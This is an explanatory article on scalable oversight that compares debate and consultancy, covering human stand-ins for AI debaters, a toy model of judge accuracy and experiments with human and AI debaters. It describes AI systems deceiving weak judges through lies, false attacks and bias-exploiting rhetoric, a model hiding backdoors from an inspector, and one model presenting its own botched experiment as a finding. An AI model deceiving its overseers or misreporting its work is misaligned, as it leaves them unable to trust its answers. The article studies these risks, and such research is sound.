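# Could the best debate or oversight structure for humans be the wrong one for AI?

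## Why people were used to stand in for AI debaters

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that know more, or reason better, than their supervisors. A standard way to train these systems is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training adjusts the model towards answers that earn high ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from one that merely looks good.

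Debate is a proposed way to oversee AI in which two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. When the idea first appeared, no AI system could hold a debate in ordinary language, so researchers had people play the debaters. They hoped that the rules that worked best for people would also work best for AI. That hope could turn out to be wrong, because AI systems have different strengths and weaknesses from people.

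### Judging an answer one cannot check

*Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments at OpenAI with questions that the experts understood well and the judges found very confusing. A question of this kind is whether the water level in a glass falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing, so the melted ice exactly fills the space that the cube took up below the surface. But "the level falls, because the air escapes and water fills the gap" sounds about as plausible to somebody who has not worked it through.

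If the rater is that person, training will reward the story about the escaping air. Barnes and Christiano compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy and incorrect answers. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that a system trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people rate best. They expected the problem to grow as systems improved, because a more capable system can give wrong answers that are harder to spot.

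Longer outputs are even harder to judge. The ice cube example takes only two sentences, but an AI agent working on its own may produce a whole software project. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats such output as very difficult even for an expert to judge directly.

### Four ways to arrange the conversation

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the original version of debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two debaters each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge who knows less than they do then decides which debater wins and which loses. In this version the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but experimenters have usually assigned them opposing answers, one right and one wrong.

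In the ice cube example, one debater says that the water level stays the same and the other says that it falls. The second explains that the bubble takes up room under the water and that the air will escape. The first replies that a floating cube pushes aside its own weight in water, and that the bubble adds almost no weight. The judge now only has to decide whether an air bubble makes an ice cube noticeably heavier, which doesn't require having studied physics. Irving and colleagues rest the whole proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments are needed to find out whether it holds in any given setting.

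Irving and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to think that debate could help a judge answer questions far beyond the judge's own ability. They model the judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a single system proposes an answer x and H only checks it, H can answer questions of the form "is there an x such that H(q, x) = 1?", which make up the class NP. If an opponent may then give any reply y, the form becomes "is there an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1?" Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and when the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory however long the computation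 takes. They call this only an analogy, and it assumes that both debaters always find their best move. A short debate can stand for the enormous tree of possible arguments only because strong players would have taken a better branch if there had been one, much as an amateur can learn from a single game between two Go professionals which of them is probably stronger.

To learn whether the second debater helps, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, and in those sessions the judge hears only the most convincing case the adviser can make for it. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which the model is as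 likely to mislead as to inform. Everyday use of AI is similar. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy.

How wrong answers are assigned matters a good deal when comparing debate with consultancy. Experimenters score each structure by judge accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge reaches the correct answer. In standard consultancy, the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to argue for, and if it chooses correctly nine times in ten, the same judge would score 90%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested both versions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* and concede that standard consultancy is probably a weak baseline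 for this reason. A claim that debate beats consultancy can therefore mean different things depending on which version was tested.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed the forced lying from both sides of the comparison. In their proposer-critic debate, a proposer gives an answer and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge then decides whether the answer is right. If the proposer makes an honest mistake about the bubble, the critic brings up the weight of the air. Open consultancy is the same setup without the critic, so any difference in accuracy comes from the critic.

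### People in the debaters' seats

When "AI Safety via Debate" proposed the method in 2018, very little of it could be tested with machines. The paper's one machine experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs, one of them arguing for a false label, took turns revealing single pixels to an image classifier that saw nothing else. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels picked at random, and 88.9% of the time when the two programs picked them. The result was encouraging, but the experiment involved no language and no human judge.

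A year later, Irving and Askell proposed studying debate through social science experiments in which people would play both debaters and the judge. Debates in natural language were "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems", and the greatest uncertainty about debate concerned the judge, who would be human however capable AI became. Open questions included whether people notice when a debater misleads them, whether training can make them better at it, and which rules help. Toy tasks could not answer these questions, since the weaknesses of human judgment might appear only in realistic arguments about difficult or value-laden matters. Irving and Askell likened the method to the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person plays the part of a machine that does not exist yet, although in their experiments nobody would hide that the debaters were human.

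The human debaters still had to know or understand more than the judge, as an advanced AI would. One solution is an information gap, where the debaters have seen a text or picture that the judge has not. Irving and colleagues had described this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". The other is an ability gap, where everybody sees the same question but the debaters understand it better, as a physicist understands the ice cube. Irving and Askell added that the experimenters must know the true answer, the false one must be plausible, and the judge must be able to check at least some facts. The liar should also not reveal the lie through tone of voice or hesitation, signs that an AI might not show.

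Irving and Askell's own first attempts were informal. Two experts debated a question from theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who had little chance to interrupt. The layperson picked the liar, after misunderstanding the question in a way the honest debater never discovered. In a second debate, on a different question, the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest side. Two debates can't establish whether letting judges ask questions helps in general. But Irving and Askell mainly concluded that the structure of a debate matters a great deal, and people can test different structures on each other long before AI debaters are ready.

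Other researchers later used human debaters too. Barnes and Christiano describe their expert debaters as "stand-ins for highly capable ML systems" and set a target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. Michael and colleagues recruited members of New York University's debate team, also as a proxy for powerful future AI.

### Why a comparison might carry over when a score does not

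Suppose that human debates under some set of rules, structure A, lead judges to the truth 90% of the time. We could not safely expect 90% from advanced AI debaters. Irving and Askell warn that an absolute result may hold in an experiment with simple tasks but break down later. They put more hope in relative results, such as "structure A is reliably better than structure B", which "may be more likely to generalize". A relative result that does generalize is enough to act on, because the designers of an oversight scheme have to choose among the structures they have.

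They do not explain why the comparison should be more reliable than the scores, but their reasoning may be as follows. Suppose structure A scores 90% with human debaters and structure B scores 80%. With AI debaters, the questions get harder and the lies subtler, so A drops to 70% and B to 60%. Neither original score predicted the new one, but the advice to use A was still right. It holds as long as A loses less than ten points more than B does. That is reasonable to expect if stronger debaters mainly make judging harder under every structure, but experiments with human debaters alone cannot test that assumption.

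The same paper makes two further points that somewhat reduce the risk of relying on human experiments. The experiments do not have to find the single best structure. They can narrow the options and leave the final choice to tests with real AI systems. This protects against a mistaken ranking, as long as the structure that is best for AI has not already been eliminated. Irving and Askell also trust failures more than successes. They expect alignment to get harder, so a scheme that fails with human debaters is unlikely to do better with more advanced ones. This second point is weaker than it looks, because a structure can fail with people when the honest debater is not good enough to find the flaw in the other side's argument, and a better debater might find it.

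The paper lists the need for "strong out-of-domain generalization" among its reasons to worry. It describes all-human debate as an imperfect match for debate between AIs, and calls it "a hard ask" for results to hold when AIs replace the human debaters. It calls the problem fundamental because the future systems were not yet available for experiments. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), the short notice that accompanied the paper, includes none of these caveats and states that "lessons learned in the human case can be transferred to ML".

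The experiments need to measure how accurate judges are when the debaters play well, because training will push AI debaters towards whatever wins. An experiment with debaters picked at random might find that honest debaters win, and miss that practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Irving and Askell therefore wanted to train the debaters before measuring the judges' accuracy, which takes time and may have to be repeated for every new task. They were especially concerned about debaters of unequal skill. If the person who has to defend "the level falls" is a reluctant or clumsy liar, the judge will get the ice cube question right for that reason, and the debate structure will seem more effective than it is.

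*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a more skilful debater could gain without being any more right. The researchers had AI models debate detective stories with known culprits, then rewrote one side's speeches to use needless jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early anchoring claim. Among 369 human judges, these changes moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure describes tricks chosen for their promise, much as a debater trained to win would choose them.

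An effect of that size is close to the ten-point lead in the example above, and it may differ between structures. So the relative result might not hold for AI debaters either. Structure A could beat structure B with human debaters while B beats A with AI debaters, which is called a ranking reversal. This is a stronger claim than saying that A's lead shrinks with AI debaters, since a two-point lead still favours A, or that experiments with AI debaters find no difference, which leaves the choice open. If the ranking did reverse, careful experiments with people would have led the designers to choose the worse structure.

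### Why the question outlived its first reason

AI systems can now debate in ordinary language, so researchers no longer need human experts such as physicists to stand in for them. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments in front of human judges. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while standard consultancy did not improve accuracy.

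However, the AI that researchers most want to supervise does not exist yet. A debate between today's models is evidence about stronger future models only if the result still holds when the debaters change again. Irving and Askell had to make the same kind of assumption when they used people in place of AI. Barnes and Christiano had already recognized that even if a structure withstood the most devious human debaters they could find, they might well remain unsure that it would withstand superhuman ones. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate clearly outperformed consultancy with human debaters, but not with GPT-4 in their place.

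Researchers have also used stand-ins for the judge. Human judges are slow and expensive, so Kenton and colleagues replaced them with weaker language models, and Elasky and colleagues likewise used a stronger model as debater and a weaker one as judge. Carro and colleagues' results give some reason for caution about this substitution too. The debates that helped their human judges gave most of the AI judges no comparable benefit. One of those models, Claude Sonnet 4, went from 85.3% accuracy to 78.9% after reading them, although a drop of that size could still be chance (p = .068).

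## How a change of debaters can reverse a ranking

A change of debaters can reverse a ranking only if it hurts one structure more than the other, which depends on the skills that matter in each. Results in consultancy depend on how well an adviser can make a case, true or false. Results in debate also depend on how well the honest side can expose a false case and how well the dishonest side can discredit a true one. An AI system might be far better than people at discrediting true cases and only slightly better at exposing false ones.

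### A toy model of consultancy and debate

A simple algebraic model makes this more precise. It is only an illustration, because it leaves out a great deal and several of the numbers used with it below are invented.

In standard consultancy, the adviser argues for the right answer half the time. The judge wrongly rejects an honest adviser with probability f, and a dishonest adviser fools the judge with probability l. Judge accuracy in consultancy is therefore

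C = 1 − (f + l)/2.

In debate, the judge hears a true case and a false case every time. The false case would still fool the judge with probability l if it went unanswered, but the honest debater can reply. Let r be the probability that the reply defeats a false case that would otherwise have worked. In the ice cube example, r is the chance that the honest debater shows the judge that the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. A false case therefore succeeds with probability l(1 − r).

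The dishonest debater can also attack. "My opponent has forgotten that ice shrinks when it melts, so the level must fall" starts from a true fact and draws the wrong conclusion. Let a be the probability that a false attack sinks the true case. This does happen: Michael and colleagues report human debates in which the judge voted for the wrong answer because the dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one was lying. The judge gets the right answer only if the false case fails and the true case survives, so judge accuracy in debate is

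D = (1 − l(1 − r))(1 − a).

Setting D equal to C and solving for a gives the point at which the two structures tie:

a = 1 − C/(1 − l(1 − r)).

Consultancy wins above that value. Debate's accuracy would be 1 − l(1 − r) if false attacks never worked, so consultancy wins only if false attacks cancel everything that debate gains from rebuttal.

Debate is also more exposed to lies, because every debate has a dishonest debater but only half of all consultancies have a dishonest adviser. If l rises by one percentage point, consultancy loses half a point and debate loses (1 − r)(1 − a) points. So when false attacks are rare, debate loses less than consultancy as liars become more skilful only if the honest debater can rebut more than about half of the lies that would otherwise have worked.

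### Four sets of debaters

The table applies the formulas to four sets of debaters. The experiment by Michael and colleagues suggested the value of l for the human-like debaters and the values of f and l for the clumsy AI. The other values are made up.

| Debaters | f | l | r | a | Consultancy | Debate | Consultancy wins if a is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 10% | 40% | 70% | 5% | 75% | 84% | 15% |
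| Clumsy AI | 26% | 13% | 20% | 12% | 81% | 79% | 10% |
| Very able AI, few successful false attacks | 5% | 60% | 90% | 5% | 68% | 89% | 28% |
| Very able AI, many successful false attacks | 5% | 60% | 90% | 35% | 68% | 61% | 28% |

The human-like debaters lie well, but their opponents catch most of the lies. Without rebuttal, false cases would fool the judge 40% of the time. Rebuttal lowers this to 12%, and debate leads by about nine points.

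The clumsy AI is a poor liar, which helps consultancy and leaves a debate opponent with little to expose. Debate would reach 90% without false attacks, but they bring it down to 79%. The ranking has reversed, but consultancy leads by less than two points, and an experiment would need roughly 9,000 sessions under each structure to have a good chance of detecting that lead. For comparison, Carro and colleagues had 507 judges across all five of their experiments with people.

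The very able AI tells lies that fool the judge 60% of the time, so consultancy falls to 68%. It also rebuts 90% of such lies when it argues for the truth. If its false attacks still succeed only 5% of the time, debate's lead grows to about 22 points. Supporters of debate hope for this pattern, in which debate becomes more valuable as the debaters improve. But if the false attacks succeed 35% of the time, debate drops to 61% and consultancy wins by six points.

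The two very able AIs differ only in how well they attack true cases. Debate is the wrong choice for the one with the better attacks, even though it is, if anything, the more capable debater. So knowing that a new set of debaters is more capable overall doesn't tell us which structure will work better. The ranking flips twice as the debaters improve, first from the clumsy AI to the human-like debaters, and then from those to the very able AI with strong attacks.

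Still, false attacks reverse the ranking at the top of the range only if they improve much more than lies do. The very able AI's lies work one and a half times as often as those of the human-like debaters. If its false attacks had improved in the same proportion, they would succeed 7.5% of the time, and debate would still beat consultancy by 87% to 68%. To reverse the ranking, they have to succeed more than 28% of the time, over five times as often as in the human-like case. Weak rebuttals could also reverse it. If the AI's lies were so complicated that the honest side could rebut only half of them, debate would fall just below consultancy even if false attacks still succeeded only 5% of the time.

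### Do the skills improve together?

The argument for trusting human experiments is much stronger if general ability raises all of these skills at similar rates. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related question in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had AI models play games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to maintain it. They gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role and compared these ratings with a rating of the model's general ability. (In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.)

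They describe the relationship between a model's general ability and its skill in a role as a line with two flat ends. Below some minimum of general ability, the model can't play the role at all, and small improvements make no difference. Above that minimum, skill in the role rises in a straight line until further gains in general ability no longer improve it. The slope of the line shows how much skill in the role increases for a given gain in general ability.

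The slopes differed a lot between tasks. In Mafia, a party game in which villagers try to find a hidden killer, detection improved faster with general ability than deception did. When one model hid a backdoor in a computer program and another inspected the code, the attacker improved faster than the inspector. More capable models were more likely to write a backdoor that worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to get past the inspector. The attacker's single score combined skill at programming with skill at hiding things, and only the programming had improved.

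In debates on questions about common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but the debaters' rating stayed flat as their capability rose. In the toy model, this means that D stays the same as debaters become more capable. That is mild evidence against the case in which false attacks succeed 35% of the time, and also against the hope that debate steadily improves as debaters do. However, Engels and colleagues tested existing models, and a debater trained specifically to win might attack much better than its general ability would suggest.

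More recent evidence shows how uneven AI systems are in other kinds of work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and helped solve longstanding open problems. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

The same generation of models struggles with parts of ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, had trouble picking out the main findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17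 points below Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability.

In an earlier round of the same tests, reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An honest debater with this weakness could argue skilfully from its own mistake, which would give its opponent a good reason to attack.

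Finding mistakes and coming up with ideas also seem to be separate skills. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that when AI agents were asked to invent a new training method, the best result achieved only 15% of the improvement from a method devised by people. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. They checked results reliably when they could run the code, but produced few new ideas. Rebuttal in a debate is a kind of checking, so these results give some reason to expect a high r on questions where a debater can run a program to test the other side's claim. They give less reason to expect it on questions of history or ethics, where there is no code to run.

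People's skills are uneven too. A brilliant physicist may be a hopeless liar. But AI systems are uneven in different ways, which matters for a reversal, and those ways are getting harder to predict. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, argues that the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors, which makes them harder to describe. None of this work measured how well AI systems rebut lies or discredit true arguments. It makes a reversal more plausible by showing that one skill can get far ahead of another, but that skill could just as well be rebuttal.

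### What the toy model leaves out

The formula for debate treats a successful lie and a successful false attack as independent events. In practice the same judge may fall for both, for example because they are tired or find the topic confusing. For the very able AI with strong attacks, debate accuracy would be 65% if the two kinds of failure overlapped as much as possible and 59% if they never overlapped. Consultancy, at 68%, is more accurate either way. For the clumsy AI, debate accuracy could be anywhere from 78% to 88%, so consultancy's small lead could easily become a clear deficit.

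A debater's skill may also depend on whether it believes what it is arguing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that, on subjective questions, models were more persuasive in both debate and consultancy when they defended positions that matched their prior beliefs. Yet in side-by-side comparisons, the arguments that went against the models' beliefs were rated higher for quality, particularly for clarity and relevance. If the same pattern holds on factual questions, an AI that knows the right answer will be less convincing when it has to argue for the wrong one, which lowers l and perhaps a. An AI that sincerely believes the wrong answer would not be less convincing for this reason. In the same experiments, when debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage, so a and r also depend on the speaking order.

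The values of f and l also vary with the question and the judge, but researchers can at least measure them directly. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports experiments in which people took a ten-question quiz while a human or an AI tried to steer them towards the right or the wrong answer. Both the human persuaders and the quiz takers could earn money for doing well. A design like this separates truthful from deceptive persuasion, as the toy model does. Rebuttal and false attack are harder to isolate because both happen within the same debate and the verdict reflects their combined effect.

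The comparison also changes if advisers may choose their own answers. If an adviser in open consultancy picks the right answer with probability p, accuracy is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − l). With the human-like values and p = 90%, accuracy is 87%, higher than the 84% for debate with assigned answers. This is not a ranking reversal, because the debaters have not changed. The calculation assumes that f and l stay the same, but a judge who knows that the adviser is usually right would probably trust the adviser more, and so reject fewer honest answers and accept more wrong ones.

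### Smaller leads, reversals and harm

A change of debaters can weaken a result from human experiments without reversing it. If false attacks by the human-like debaters succeeded 10% of the time instead of 5%, debate would lead consultancy by four points instead of nine. A lead that small might not be worth much extra expense. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's lead over consultancy also shrank in experiments when Kenton and colleagues moved from hidden texts to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which stronger models advised weaker judges.

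A structure can rank first and still do harm, compared with letting the judge work alone. Suppose a judge working alone would be right 65% of the time. With the very able AI and its strong false attacks, consultancy would raise that to 68%, and debate would lower it to 61%. If the judge alone were right 90% of the time, both structures would do harm with every set of debaters in the table, even where debate easily beats consultancy. Beating consultancy therefore doesn't show that debate is useful. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes, in its review of earlier experiments, that without an information gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking the weaker AI judge directly. Whether debate helps can also depend on the judge. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to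 get worse.

The worst kind of harm is a training signal that rewards wrong answers. In debate, arguing for the truth wins with probability D and arguing for a falsehood wins with probability 1 − D, so honesty has an advantage of 2D − 1. In consultancy, the judge accepts honest advice with probability 1 − f and dishonest advice with probability l, so the advantage is 1 − f − l, which equals 2C − 1. Under either structure, training favours the truth on average as long as judge accuracy is above 50%. In debate's worst row of the table, honesty still has an advantage of 22 points, against 35 in consultancy. Debate would reward lying only if false attacks succeeded more than 47% of the time.

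However, average accuracy can hide a serious problem. An accuracy of 84% could mean that the honest side wins 84% of the debates on every question, in which case training favours the truth on all of them. It could also mean that the honest side always wins on 84 questions out of 100 and always loses on the other 16. Training would then teach the debater to argue for the wrong answer on those 16, and a model trained long enough against the same judge could learn to recognize such questions.

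## Experiments with human and AI debaters

The 2023 experiment that introduced consultancy provides the most direct evidence on whether the ranking of debate and consultancy depends on who is arguing. Michael and colleagues tested both methods with human judges, first with people arguing and then with GPT-4. Judges were ten percentage points more accurate with debate than with consultancy when people argued, but two points less accurate with debate when GPT-4 did. The experiment was too small to establish that switching to AI reverses the ranking, and within months another group found debate well ahead with AI debaters on the same kind of task.

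### Stories the judge could not read

The experiment relied on the debaters knowing more than the judge. Its questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, and were about old science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters each. The researchers chose questions that most readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but that every reader had got right with unlimited time. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only the question and two answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. This gave the judge little basis for choosing between them. In 91% of the sessions, the judge initially gave each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

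Debaters could show the judge short extracts from the story, which the software highlighted to confirm they were word for word. In each round of a debate, each side could write up to 750 characters, including 250 of quotation. A consultant could write twice as much, which kept the total per round the same. Judges could ask questions after each round, gave a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop. Their score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is their final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds they requested. The penalty discouraged them from drawing out a session until they had seen most of the story.

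The nineteen human participants were twelve undergraduates from New York University's debate team, six members of the research team and a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. They served as both debaters and judges. GPT-4 received the story, the rules and two sample transcripts, but no training in debate.

| Debaters | Structure | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) |
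|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Debate's lead with human debaters is statistically significant (p = .04), and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies. The two GPT-4 conditions do not differ significantly. The judges' scores show much the same pattern. A judge who said 50/50 and stopped at once would have scored −1. The average was −0.89 in human debates, −1.24 in human consultancies, −1.20 in GPT-4 debates and −1.16 in GPT-4 consultancies, so by this measure only the human debates were better on average than stopping at once.

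### How GPT-4's weaknesses helped consultancy

Human consultants assigned to defend the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Surprisingly, judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%).

Michael and colleagues suggest that a badly executed lie gives the judge a strong signal. Once GPT-4 had contradicted itself, or had made a good case for the other answer when asked to, the judge could be fairly sure it was arguing for the wrong answer. An honest GPT-4 gave no such signal, so the judge always had some doubt. The judges shared tips for catching GPT-4 in a lie, such as asking it to summarize the whole story, which might reveal the right answer. The "clumsy AI" in the toy model is based on these sessions.

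The same clumsiness hurt debate. GPT-4 gave the judge about a third as much new quoted text per round as human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier extracts, compared with 3% for people. On a scale from 1 to 5, judges rated people's engagement with their opponents' arguments at 2.5 on average and GPT-4's at 1.6. A second debater who hardly responds to the first adds little to what a single adviser would provide.

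For example, one question that the researchers ran in all four conditions was about a story called "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans. The judge has to decide why he does it. The right answer is that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans.

In the human debate, the honest side quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, stolen from the Cubans, in a stolen car. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. In the human consultancy, the adviser argued for the wrong answer over eleven turns and never mentioned the invoice in the car, even when the judge asked what evidence the other side would use. The judge suspected something was missing but still chose the wrong answer.

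The two copies of GPT-4 debated for seven rounds, mostly using the same few quotations. The judge called the debate circular and chose the right answer with 65% confidence. When GPT-4 acted as a consultant, its judge reached 99% confidence, but the researchers had assigned it to argue for the right answer, so its success can't be compared with that of the lying human. The researchers also picked this example because it was interesting, and other questions may have gone differently.

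### Is it a ranking reversal?

Debate led by 10 points with people and trailed by 2 with GPT-4, so changing the debaters moved its lead by 12 points. To see how easily chance could produce such a shift, we can treat each session as an independent trial. An accuracy of p measured over n sessions then has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Adding up the four variances and taking the square root gives the standard error of the shift:

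√(0.84 × 0.16/154 + 0.74 × 0.26/96 + 0.78 × 0.22/87 + 0.80 × 0.20/76) ≈ 0.083

The shift is about 1.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval of −4 to 28 points. If the choice of debaters made no difference to debate's lead, a shift at least this large would still occur about 15% of the time. The result suggests that the choice of debaters mattered but does not establish it.

A reversal also requires consultancy to be truly better than debate when GPT-4 does the arguing, and the evidence for that is even weaker. Consultancy's two-point lead has a standard error of more than six points. The results are compatible with anything from a lead of about 15 points for consultancy to a lead of about 11 points for debate, which would be as large as debate's lead with human debaters.

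The way the researchers collected the data adds to the uncertainty. They gathered sessions from February to August 2023 but developed consultancy only in June and added GPT-4 only in July. Participants joined and left during those months. Many judges had already practiced a lot with human debates by the time they met their first consultant or AI debater. This may have made human debate look better than it is, although its average also includes early sessions, when everyone was still learning.

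Michael and colleagues tried to correct for one of these problems with a statistical model that allows for differences in skill between judges. Human debate still did better than human consultancy, but the difference was barely significant (p = .049). GPT-4 consultancy did as well as human debate, and GPT-4 debate did somewhat worse than both, though not significantly. Judges also appeared to vary far more in GPT-4 consultancies than in any other condition, so the 80% in the table may depend a good deal on which judges took part.

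### More skill, or just different debaters?

Michael and colleagues saw GPT-4 as a weak debater and the students as skilled ones, and concluded that as debaters improve, debate gets better and consultancy gets worse. On this reading, GPT-4 was not yet good enough for debate to help, and the human results were the better guide to future AI. They did not present their results as a warning against human experiments.

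Their analysis of the judges' mistakes gives this some support. In 46% of the human debates with a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence from the story, which a better debater might have found. In 52% of the human consultancies with a wrong verdict, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, and a better liar would presumably hide it more effectively. Each percentage is based on only about 25 sessions.

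However, comparing two kinds of debater is not enough to establish a trend. Accuracy was six points higher with people than with GPT-4 in debate and six points lower in consultancy, but neither difference is significant on its own (p is about .26 and .35 by the formula above). Even if both differences are real, people and GPT-4 differed in much more than overall skill. GPT-4 repeated itself, quoted little, and gave itself away when it had to lie. Any of these habits could have produced the result, and a future AI might keep only some of them.

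The argument from mistakes is also one-sided, because better debaters would be better both at finding evidence for the truth and at attacking it. Michael and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the dishonest side may have winning strategies that their debaters did not discover. As we saw in the toy model, further gains in skill could either increase debate's lead or eliminate it, and we can't learn which from an experiment with only these two kinds of debater.

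GPT-4 also differed from people in that OpenAI had trained it to be helpful and honest. Michael and colleagues note that this may partly explain why it lied so badly. If so, the good result for consultancy reflected the training of one model, and might not hold for an AI that had learned to deceive. But GPT-4 may have struggled simply because it had read the story and could see that its answer was wrong. Later models had the same trouble arguing against their own beliefs, but they were willing to do it. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), models that could choose a side tended to pick the one that would suit the judge they had been told about over the one they had favoured before.

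### Earlier debates that did not help

A year earlier, two experiments with human debaters had shown no benefit from debate on these stories. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 professional writers to argue for right and wrong answers to QuALITY questions, and gave them a bonus whenever a judge chose their side. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three extracts from the story.

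The 194 judges had 90 seconds to answer each question and could search the story during that time. With the story alone, they were right 63–70% of the time, depending on how the researchers had selected the wrong answer. Accuracy was 72–74% when the judges also saw the extracts, and 68–72% when they saw both the extracts and the arguments, so the arguments didn't help beyond the evidence that came with them. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the judges said they had come to ignore the arguments because they didn't trust them.

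The two sides had written their arguments independently, so judges may have needed to see each side reply to the other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a round in which writers attacked the argument for the other answer. Judges who saw the story, the extracts and both rounds of argument were right 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only the story and the extracts. When judges had a stronger reason to abstain if unsure, accuracy was 64.7% with the arguments and 66.7% without them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

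Neither experiment included consultancy, so they can't show which structure is better. They do show that debate can give poor results even with human debaters. Michael and colleagues point to three changes that may explain why their debates went better: the judge could prolong the debate until satisfied, could question the debaters, and could not read the story. The first two pressed debaters to defend their claims, and the third made the judge rely on the debaters.

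### Better AI debaters on the same stories

A few months after the GPT-4 result, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a very different one. Its experiments also used QuALITY stories that the judge could not read, and software that marked which quotations were genuine. But the debaters and consultants were a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which could work out its argument in private notes before speaking. It also wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one that seemed most persuasive. This procedure, called best-of-16 sampling, makes a model more persuasive without further training.

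In Khan and colleagues' experiment, human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies, and 60% when they saw only the question. The researchers had selected 21 judges from an initial 30, partly for the quality of their explanations, and collected 953 verdicts in the final phase. Debate's lead over consultancy was significant whether or not the judges could ask questions, but only narrowly when they could (p = .048).

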